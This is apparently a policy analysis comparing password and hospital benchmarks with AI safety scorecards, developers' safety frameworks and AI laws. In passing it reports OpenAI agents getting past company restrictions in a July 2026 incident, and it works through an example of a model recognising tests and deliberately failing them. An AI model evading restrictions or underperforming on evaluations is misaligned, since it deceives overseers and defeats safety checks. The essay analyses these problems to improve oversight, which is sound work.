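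They measured a password's strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the estimated number of guesses an attacker needs. An eight-character password got 4 bits for its first character and 2 for each of the other seven, making 18. A rule that required capitals and symbols added 6 bits, and a check against a dictionary of common passwords added up to 6 more, for a total of up to 30. Since 2⁶ is 64, they were estimating that requiring capitals and symbols made a password 64 times as hard to guess.

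The authors expected many users to put the capital letter at the start and the symbol at the end, called the benefit "probably modest", and told readers to treat the estimates as a very rough rule of thumb.

NIST's actual requirement at the second of its four security levels was that an attacker guessing passwords online have no more than a 1 in 16,384 chance of success over a password's lifetime. By the authors' calculation, a system with 30-bit passwords could meet this limit while allowing about 65,000 wrong guesses per account. Without the 6 bits credited for requiring capitals and symbols, it could allow only about 1,000. Organisations could therefore allow many more wrong guesses by imposing that rule, whether or not it made passwords much harder to guess. NIST left them free to choose how to meet the limit, but its way of measuring the outcome favoured the rule over other methods.

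Forced password changes are older than Burr's 2004 appendix. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) cites a Defense Department guideline from 1985. When cracking a password took months, changing it every month could defeat the attack. *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) says the advice to change passwords every 90 days came from Burr's appendix, but the appendix contains no such advice. Its examples assume changes every two years or every ten years.

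The guidance quickly became influential. NIST produced it for federal agencies, as requested in a memorandum (NIST, 2004), but businesses used it too. In *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues doubted that any other document had influenced password policies as much.

Users met the new requirements with as little effort as possible. Weir and colleagues note that people who have to include three digits often add "123" to a weak password. Forced password changes produce similar habits. In *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*, Schneier gives the example of "tarheels#1", which might become "tarheels#2" or "tarheels#11" at the next change.

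Zhang and colleagues measured how much such habits help an attacker who already knows an old password. They obtained encrypted passwords from 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where users had to choose a new password every three months. They cracked as many as they could, which left 7,752 accounts suitable for the study. They then wrote a program that applied small changes to an old password, such as replacing 1 with 2 or moving a symbol. They used four fifths of the accounts to find the most common changes, and the program tried those first on the rest.

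With unlimited guesses, the program found the later password for 41% of accounts, in under three seconds on average for each success. A simpler version, designed for websites that lock an account after a few mistakes, succeeded on 17% of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. Even among the fifth of accounts with the strongest passwords by NIST's method, the program succeeded on 40%. The researchers suggest that people who work hard on one password may not want to repeat the effort three months later.

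The sample included only accounts where the team had cracked at least one password, so it left out some of the most careful users. But even if the method had failed on every excluded account, it would still have succeeded on about 31% of the original 10,374. Forced changes could still have locked attackers out of many accounts, but they also annoyed users and led to weaker habits. Zhang and colleagues thought it might be better to abolish forced changes and ask users for one much stronger password.

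In a paper at the same October 2010 conference, Weir and colleagues tested the composition rules on more than 32 million passwords stolen from the company RockYou. They found that NIST's score was not a valid measure of how well a password policy resists guessing. NIST's calculation treated every guess as equally likely to succeed, whereas real attackers begin with the most popular passwords. The stolen passwords came from social media users, who may take less care than employees at work, but the mistake in the calculation applies to both groups.

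Fourteen months later, NIST published a revised guideline. Morgan (2011), in *Password scheme design tool*, noted that it had grown from 54 pages to 109 and still had an appendix on password entropy, the technical name for the score in bits. The British government changed its advice in 2015. NIST completely rewrote its guideline in June 2017, giving largely similar advice, according to Bentham's Gaze, an information security blog.

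The 2017 text said that organisations "should not" require mixtures of characters or regular password changes. This was only a recommendation, so an organisation could keep both rules and still comply. According to Rolling Thunder Security, the wording became "shall not" in 2025. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* now forbids both practices, though organisations must still force a change if there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. It relies instead on longer passwords and a list of forbidden ones.

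### Why did the password rules last longer?

The table counts each delay from the first strong evidence of harm to the revision of the original benchmark.

| | Four-hour rule | Password rules |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark introduced | 2004 | June 2004 |
| Strong contrary evidence | June 2007 (Kanwar and colleagues) | October 2010 (Zhang and colleagues; Weir and colleagues) |
| Revision | By July 2008 | June 2017 |
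| Delay | 13 months at most | 6 years and 8 months |

These figures depend on the starting date. Counting from the beginning of 2006, before Metersky and colleagues published their warning, would give the hospital rule a delay of up to two and a half years. For passwords, Anne Adams and Angela Sasse had criticised standard policies in 1999, before NIST's guidance existed. In their survey, half of the respondents said they linked their passwords through a common element. The password rules lasted much longer than the hospital rule whichever starting dates are used.

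One reason is that hospitals could see their mistakes. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia on admission often learns within days whether the diagnosis was right, and researchers can count the errors from ordinary records. Passwords, by contrast, are secret, and NIST complained in 2004 that system administrators were reluctant to share them. Good evidence came only after a thief published millions of passwords and a university released data from closed accounts.

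Dangerous-capability evaluations are more like passwords in this respect, since a test's mistakes may stay hidden for years and outside researchers may not have access to the results needed to find them sooner.

Control over the rule also mattered. The bodies that set the four-hour limit also ran the scoring, so they could change what hospitals had to report. NIST could revise its guideline, but not the company policies and industry standards that had borrowed from it. Suppose an industry standard copies a NIST rule and comes up for review every three years, while a company that follows the standard reviews its policy every two. Even if both drop the rule at the first opportunity, the company could keep it for almost five years after NIST drops it.

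Copying also separates a rule from its source. Many people believed that NIST recommended 90-day password changes, and they could keep following that advice without checking what NIST had written. In September 2024, more than seven years after the reversal, Hickford asked NIST for plainer wording because many security professionals he had worked with still thought it recommended regular changes (*Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, 2024). One person's experience can't show how many organisations kept the rule or for how long, but it does show that a revision can take years to reach even people who work in the field.

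The difference in control is only partial, since insurers had also copied the hospital measure. The measure also had well-organised opponents. Emergency doctors dealt with its consequences every day, published studies in medical journals and had a professional academy to argue for them, whereas most people who disliked changing their passwords could only complain to their employer's IT department.

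### How often does this happen?

This comparison includes these two rules because they failed, so it can show that a benchmark can spread a poor method and keep it in use, but not how often this happens. American hospitals began publicly reporting ten quality measures in 2004, and Wachter called antibiotic timing the first truly dangerous measure of the public reporting era. That suggests most of the early measures did no comparable harm, or at least none that anyone had noticed by 2008.

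There is also a bias in the other direction. A weak method would still look like good practice if nobody had tested it, and researchers can measure the full delay only after somebody has replaced it. A table of delays would therefore omit any rule that is never revised.

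## Have AI developers' safety practices improved since they began to be compared?

Regular scorecards of AI developers began only in 2024, so their effects have had little time to appear. The record so far is mixed. Grades for the leading companies barely changed between the two latest editions of the AI Safety Index, and several of those companies have weakened their written promises. But in the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work for safety reasons, soon after reviewers had criticised them for backing away from promises to pause.

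### Grades over time

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024, when seven experts graded six companies. It has published three more editions since, the latest in July 2026. The last two are the easiest to compare, because 35 of the latest edition's 37 indicators come from the one before. On the institute's scale, an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0.

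| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 |
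| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | |

The average for the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Adding Mistral lowers the 2026 average to 1.27, but this further drop reflects the change in the list of companies rather than worse practices.

The letter grades make some changes look larger than they are. OpenAI dropped below a C-plus because its score fell by 0.03, to just under the 2.3 required. Meta's score rose by much more than that, and the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell by much more. xAI's grade for governance dropped from a D to an F, and its grade for sharing information dropped from a C to a D.

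Changes in the panel could explain differences as small as those of the top three. The Future of Life Institute had eight reviewers in winter 2025 and seven in summer 2026. If four experts give a company a C in every domain and a fifth gives it an F in every domain, its score is 1.6. If the fifth expert leaves, the score rises to 2.0 without any change at the company. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers can't check how much of an actual change in score comes from the panel.

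The two new indicators, on military use and the handling of serious incidents, probably matter less. Both belong to the current harms domain, where Anthropic and OpenAI improved slightly and Google DeepMind kept its grade, so the new indicators don't explain why the three companies' totals didn't rise.

Reviewers may also expect more as models become more dangerous. Anthropic's grade for risk assessment fell from a B to a C-plus, even though the institute praised its tests for autonomous research and deceptive behaviour. The same tests might have been adequate for the company's 2025 models but not for Mythos, a 2026 model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. In that case, the grade would have fallen because Anthropic's safety work had not kept up with its models, even though the company was doing no less than before.

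Some people object to the index as a whole. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that Mistral complained that the approach penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add their own safeguards. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that its reviewers share many of its concerns. If the reviewers are consistently too strict, that distorts the companies' grades more than the trend in those grades over time.

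SaferAI's 2024 ratings can't be compared with its later ones, which cover only safety frameworks. A company's score could have fallen even if its practices hadn't changed, because its research papers no longer counted.

The index has probably had its clearest effect on participation in its own survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies initially showed little or no interest in taking part. Cumming (2025) announced for the institute, in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, that five companies answered in winter 2025. Five also answered in 2026, when there were nine companies instead of eight. Taking part is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade a little by answering. The survey gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack, such as on whistleblower protections. Tegmark also said that it was affecting companies'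 internal discussions, but the Axios article gives no example of a decision it changed.

### What xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote

Two companies revised their safety frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them for SaferAI. The team could therefore apply the same criteria to the old and new versions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the index's grades. Both companies' scores fell on several criteria.

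In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. In August, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but now said only that it "may" do so. xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout the new text.

xAI had also included specific capability thresholds in its February draft. In July it released Grok 4 without the promised evaluation report. According to Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which Stelling and colleagues cite, the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The final framework appeared a month later without those thresholds. The company may have had other reasons for removing them, but anyone who had hoped to hold xAI to its draft could no longer do so.

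Google DeepMind made subtler changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its safety framework. One threshold in version 2.0 covered AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 keeps "substantially" but compares the speed with "historical rates" and drops the example. Outsiders could have used the old wording to argue that a model which doubled the pace had crossed the threshold, but the company can now more easily reply that a doubling isn't substantial.

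The company also stopped naming the three councils that oversee its framework and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". It had said it would update its safety cases through further attacks on its safeguards and new threat models. In version 3.0, it said it might update them if monitoring after release required it.

But Google DeepMind's framework improved by covering more risks, even as it became less precise about what the company would do about them. It is the only one of the twelve to cover all four risk areas that SaferAI looks for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. The Future of Life Institute also credits the company with extending its framework to misaligned models and to models that only its own staff use.

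OpenAI's framework similarly lost a good practice. Stelling and colleagues note that an early version described a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, and that no current framework contains such a commitment. The industry's best written practice has got worse on this point, so copying today's leaders would not restore the commitment.

Stelling and colleagues interpret the revisions cautiously. A company may have learned that its original promise was badly designed, or may have simplified a public document while doing more in private. A precise promise can also create legal liability. But neither xAI nor Google DeepMind published reasons for these changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies learned something or weakened their commitments. New knowledge about AI risk could explain a different threshold, but it is harder to see how it would justify replacing "will"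 or "would" with "may".

### Standards that depend on competitors

Google DeepMind also added a marginal-risk clause in version 3.0, which lets it cite competitors' models to justify a release. Meta's promise to stop only for models that "uniquely enable" a danger has a similar effect. Anthropic's version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its contribution to the risk would then be small.

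If criminals can already get help from one company's model, keeping a second model from them may protect few people. But the second model may be cheaper or more reliable, and the first company might later withdraw or fix its model.

Repeated use of such clauses can also compound small increases in risk. Suppose that two developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts a risk 10% higher than that of its competitor's latest model. The tenth release after the original model would carry about 2.6 times the original risk (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59), yet each developer could truthfully say that it had added little to what was already available. If both had applied the same 10% limit to the original model's risk, the total increase could not have exceeded 10%.

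A scorecard could slow this down by deducting marks for the clause itself, as SaferAI did with Google DeepMind. That gives a company a small reason to avoid the clause, but a company that believes a competitor is about to take its customers has a much stronger reason to keep it.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most thoroughly explained change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, issued in February 2026. Under earlier versions, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were ready.

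That promise always had an exception, which became broader over time. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception appeared in a footnote, and many people believed that the promise was binding. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct this belief.

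The table sets out the main changes that they describe.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready, subject to the exception | No general promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Tiers set out for two levels ahead | Safeguards set only for the next level |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | A commitment for a later level | A recommendation to the whole industry |
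| AI that automates AI research | First threshold at the work of an entry-level researcher | Single threshold at two years of progress in one year |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Better safeguards at competitors | No commitment to match them | A significant effort to match them at similar cost |

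Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain those against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals against which it will grade its own progress. If the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

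One of several reasons Anthropic (2026) gives for the change is that its thresholds were hard to apply. Its models now pass most of the quick tests for biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is clearly low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time it ended.

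Anthropic also says it can't meet the most demanding requirements alone. It cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would have acted by this point. It considered defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

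Williams and Freund also report an argument that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Strict rules, like strict scoring systems, can therefore make a company's reports less honest.

Anthropic says its earlier policy also did a lot of good. To meet the policy's requirements, the company developed better classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and put the third level of safeguards into effect in May 2025. This is the company's own account, but unlike most claims about the value of frameworks, it connects a written requirement to a particular safeguard.

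Anthropic also says that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones within months, and that some companies later introduced classifiers like its own. Williams and Freund agree that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. The timing is consistent with this, but METR and the British government were encouraging such policies in the same year. In any case, this would be evidence that a leading company's example influenced others, not that the regular scorecards did, since they did not yet exist.

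The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. Its reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and accused the industry of changing its own standards. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

Williams and Freund began with a similar view and became more favourable. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused under the old policy, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value the new reports because no other leading developer explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with a model.

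They still have serious concerns. Breaking a promise to pause would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high and then defends the release will attract less attention. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and it must submit its reports to outside review only in rare cases. They say that if acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. They also fear that competitors will weaken their commitments as Anthropic did, but without publishing similar reports. Competitors had already started to weaken their commitments, however. Google DeepMind's marginal-risk clause was in place before Anthropic published version 3.0.

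Anthropic replaced an outdated rule in one part of its policy and weakened a good one in another. The capability thresholds had become a poor guide because tests could not establish whether a model had crossed them, so it was reasonable to drop the rigid plan for later levels and report on overall risk. This change shows that a company can abandon a method even after scorecards and laws have adopted it. But Anthropic also gave up its commitment to protect model weights from states, although it still thinks the whole industry should provide that protection. It did so because acting alone would put it at a disadvantage, and voluntary benchmarks are weakest in this kind of prisoner's dilemma.

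The new policy also changes the level of safeguards Anthropic starts with, which can decide the outcome when companies wait for one another. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not follow. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Suppose two developers are each willing to adopt strong security if the other does. If both follow the old rule, they start with strong security and neither has a reason to relax it. If both follow the new rule, they start with weak security and each waits for the other to strengthen it, even though their preferences are the same as before.

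Comparison did little to stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Under SaferAI's scoring, the loss of that promise would lower Anthropic's score by only about 1.5 points. The Future of Life Institute's panel criticised the retreat but still raised its grade for Anthropic's framework from a C-plus in winter 2025 to a B-minus in summer 2026. The reviewers may have given the new reports more weight than the lost promise, or the change in the panel may have helped. A company reading those grades would not conclude that dropping a pause commitment would hurt its ratings much.

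### Promises and conduct in 2026

In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the company's highest threshold. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and limited access to the model's full cyber abilities.

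This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can affect what a company does. OpenAI identified a dangerous ability, said so publicly and restricted a valuable product. But in August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after Astra had come close to the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt a model's further development. Outsiders can't easily judge whether it kept to the spirit of that promise, because they would need to know whether the new safeguards were good enough and whether the old rules would have demanded more.

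The pauses in training were instead a response to incidents in which OpenAI's agents got past the company's restrictions, beginning with the attack on Hugging Face in July. A capability threshold is supposed to trigger action before any harm occurs, but these pauses came only after harm had occurred.

The incidents also involved the weakest part of the frameworks, the safeguards against loss of control. Stelling and colleagues had given companies a median score of 6% for these, the lowest for any kind of safeguard. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Stelling and colleagues had correctly identified a gap that the leading developers had not closed by the time of the attack.

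After the attack, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the live internet and began using its strongest models to look for ways out of their own restrictions. OpenAI says staff must now complete a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra seems only to have delayed the series, since iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* includes GPT-6.2 Astra test results from the safety company Gray Swan.

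Outsiders sometimes struggle to establish even basic facts about a developer's practices. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the attack. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A scorer reading public documents will have trouble judging how well a team works if reporters and the company can't agree on whether it exists.

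By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic were presenting their restraint as an argument for regulation. Grande (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, reports that their leaders pointed to recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Yet both companies had weakened their written promises to pause. Whether a scorecard showed improvement or decline would therefore have depended on whether it covered the pauses or only the written frameworks.

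A pause after an incident shows that a company was willing to stop in those circumstances, perhaps because the public and the government were watching. A firm written promise would give people some idea of what the company will do next time, when a competitor may be closer or the danger less visible.

### What caused the changes?

Researchers have no control group of leading AI developers whose safety practices aren't compared. The AI Safety Index covers nearly all the best-known companies, and those it leaves out tend to be smaller and to build less capable models. Researchers could compare thousands of chemical plants and workplaces in a programme with similar ones outside it, but there are so few frontier AI developers that even a perfect match would leave only a handful of cases.

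The timing of OpenAI's new safety reviews could easily lead an observer to give the Future of Life Institute's index too much credit. In July 2026, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff began to use a model widely. By November, OpenAI required a review at exactly that point. But OpenAI dates its stronger safeguards from the attack on Hugging Face that July. The index may have helped staff who already wanted such a review, though no public evidence shows that it did.

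The law was also changing, and the institute itself notes that companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta's better grade may therefore be partly due to those deadlines, to competition for customers who care about safety, or to the index. Competition can also lead companies to weaken their safety practices, in which case scorecards might have prevented a larger decline.

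A better test would compare practices that scorecards cover with similar ones they leave out. Suppose that over two years companies' average mark rises from 20% to 35% on the scored practices and from 20% to 30% on the unscored ones. New laws and incidents might explain the ten points that both groups gained, leaving five that scoring could explain. But companies may have moved staff from unscored practices to scored ones. In that case, the unscored practices might also have reached 35% without a scorecard, and the five-point difference would reflect only a shift of effort.

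Researchers could also look for SaferAI's influence by checking whether companies adopt the specific wording it publicly recommended, especially where no law required the same thing and no competitor had asked for it. They would also need to find out whether the new wording changed anything inside the company.

Any such study will have difficulty isolating the effect of scorecards on external auditing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have both been asking for independent audits, so companies' marks for auditing will probably rise in 2027, whether or not the scorecards influenced them.

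## Which of today's AI safety methods could be frozen by codes and laws?

A company that departs from a method listed on a scorecard can be embarrassed, but if the method is in a code or law, the company can also face legal risk. Four texts now cover the safety work of frontier developers: the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All four require developers to have a safety framework and act on it. The three American laws let developers choose most of the methods in that framework, while the EU Code requires some specific methods, including capability thresholds and tests by outsiders.

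### Following a framework or using a particular method

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* sets out the main duties of SB 53. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using a model inside the company. It must comply with this framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. A developer could meet the duty to describe its approach to each subject with either a thorough method or a superficial one. This fits the legislature's stated intention in *California SB 53* (2025) "to create more transparency".

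A developer can nevertheless bind itself to a poor method by writing it into its safety framework. Suppose it promises there to run a multiple-choice biology quiz before every release. If it ran a better laboratory trial instead, it would break its own framework, and so probably the law. But it could drop the quiz by amending the framework and publishing its reasons, so it would not be stuck with the quiz for long.

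The greater effect may be on how companies word their commitments. A developer takes on legal risk by promising a particular test, but hardly any by promising "appropriate" tests. xAI had already replaced "would" with "may" before SB 53 took effect, and the law gives other companies a reason to do the same.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement that large developers publish frameworks explaining their approach to thresholds for catastrophic risk. Legislators have already rewritten the act, before any developer had to follow it. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the 2025 version. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment limits the heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as in California, and cuts the penalty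 for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Depending on how far that power extends, the office could later require a particular safety method without another vote in the legislature.

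Illinois's SB 315 requires a framework on much the same subjects, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the act and assess its internal compliance controls. This is different from checking whether its safety methods work. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

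These audits could favour routine tests over open-ended searches for unknown dangers without naming either, because routine tests are easier to audit. A company that expects an audit therefore has a reason to promise routine tests. Few developers would want to maintain a separate framework for Illinois, so promises written with its audits in mind may end up applying everywhere.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is far more detailed. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the Commission's website. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the AI Act, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to demand information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to the *Overview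 of the Code of Practice* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

The Code requires signatories to identify a model's risks before releasing it, analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the process. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code leaves many other choices open. For example, signatories must evaluate their models, but the Code lists quizzes, practical tasks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people only as examples of how to do so.

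Some provisions are more specific but still allow alternatives. Signatories should encrypt unreleased model weights with at least 256-bit security, unless they protect the weights equally well in another way. The Code presumes that a company has divided responsibility for risk properly if it has, among other things, a board committee that oversees risk and a senior executive who monitors it and does not also run research or products. A company may organise itself differently but would have to show that its arrangement was adequate. Cautious lawyers will probably recommend the Code's arrangement, which could make it standard even though it is optional.

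The Code also has its own version of a marginal-risk clause, which lets a signatory skip the security commitments for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This makes some sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the required security then depends partly on what other companies choose to release.

| Text | When it applies | Duty to have and follow a framework | Duties that concern particular methods |
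|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Yes, for signatories | Capability tiers, model evaluations and outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Yes | Describe the approach to thresholds and outside assessment |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Yes | Explain the approach to thresholds |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Yes | Address outside evaluation; hire an independent auditor every year |

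The Code's influence may extend beyond Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter a minimum standard of practice that may indicate which norms will shape global expectations. If so, the EU's choice of methods matters even to developers subject mainly to American law.

### Where formal standards stand

A technical standard could turn these broad duties into much narrower ones. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. Signatories of the EU Code may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. A new standard could therefore affect what developers do without an amendment to either the law or the Code.

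So far, formal standards contain little that could freeze a method specific to frontier AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards through a joint committee. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that standards bodies had concentrated on a common vocabulary and on AI in general, and had recently begun to address management processes. The committee's published work includes definitions of key terms, guidance on managing risk, and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, none of which prescribes a test for weapons knowledge.

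The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act. A company that follows them will be presumed to comply with the parts of the act they cover. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, report that the Europeans will adopt some ISO/IEC standards directly but consider others inadequate for the act. Companies could therefore face one set of standards that is voluntary worldwide and another that they must in practice follow to sell in Europe.

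Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, including people who write them and people who use them. Some large technology companies send well-paid specialists to the committees, but interviewees described OpenAI and several other advanced developers as largely absent. These developers prefer faster organisations such as the Frontier Model Forum. Government institutes and industry groups also publish guidance and tests that often work like standards. Abdu and Jacobs note that evaluations are central to the work of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was NIST's AI Safety Institute until June 2025. A method may therefore become the usual one well before an ISO committee considers it.

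Formal standards are slow to develop and revise. According to Roberts and Ziosi, an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. ISO and IEC typically revise their standards every five years, although a committee can start earlier. If a committee began work on a standard for dangerous-capability evaluations in January 2027 and took 36 months, it would publish in January 2030, and the next version might not appear until 2035. A developer that released a model every four months would release nine before the standard appeared and another fifteen before its revision.

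### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is useful only if a test can show when a model has reached it. Testers have to agree on what the threshold means, which is often difficult. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, from an early version of OpenAI's framework. Reasonable observers could interpret that phrase differently. Pistillo also complains that companies' thresholds differ too much for outsiders to compare.

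The test also has to be hard enough. Suppose two models each answer 97 of 100 biology questions correctly. One could guide a beginner through building a weapon, while the other knows the textbooks but can't solve practical problems. Both score near the maximum, so the test can't distinguish them. A developer could write harder questions, but it might learn more from a practical trial, which takes longer and costs more.

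Developers have already faced this difficulty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. This partly supports thresholds, since the companies acted without waiting for proof. But once a company has added safeguards for this reason, it can't use the same tests to tell when the next model needs stronger ones. Anthropic ran a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous.

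A model may also do worse in a test than in real use because it recognises the test. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model completes at least 50 of 100 dangerous tasks. The model can complete 70% of them, but it recognises 40 as tests and fails all of those. It completes 70% of the other 60, which is 42 tasks and below the threshold.

Together, these problems make both high and low scores less useful. A high score on an easy test doesn't show how dangerous a model is. A low score used to be more informative, because a model that failed basic questions was unlikely to be much help to a criminal, but it is less reassuring if the model may have recognised the test.

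Thresholds still seem workable for some dangers. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold and restricted access to the model. Others can check whether a model has found a real flaw in software, but nobody can safely let a model help build a biological weapon to see whether it succeeds. The method may therefore be declining faster for biology than for cybersecurity.

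The EU Code requires thresholds more firmly than it requires almost any other method. For each of the four compulsory risks, signatories must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may supplement these tiers but not replace them; they may choose different criteria only for other risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable. A signatory that wanted to judge biological risk mainly by its estimated likelihood would still have to maintain capability tiers.

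As tests get too easy, a developer has to define the tier its model has not yet reached by describing, in measurable terms, an ability the model lacks. This is a problem because if no other model has that ability either, nobody can check whether the proposed test would detect it.

The Code's drafters did anticipate some weaknesses. Signatories must use techniques that reduce the chance of a model hiding its abilities, give testers adequate time and access, and allow a safety margin for abilities that the tests failed to bring out. The Code's list of possible sources of risk also includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being evaluated. These provisions make bad tests less likely, but they can't provide tests that researchers have not yet developed.

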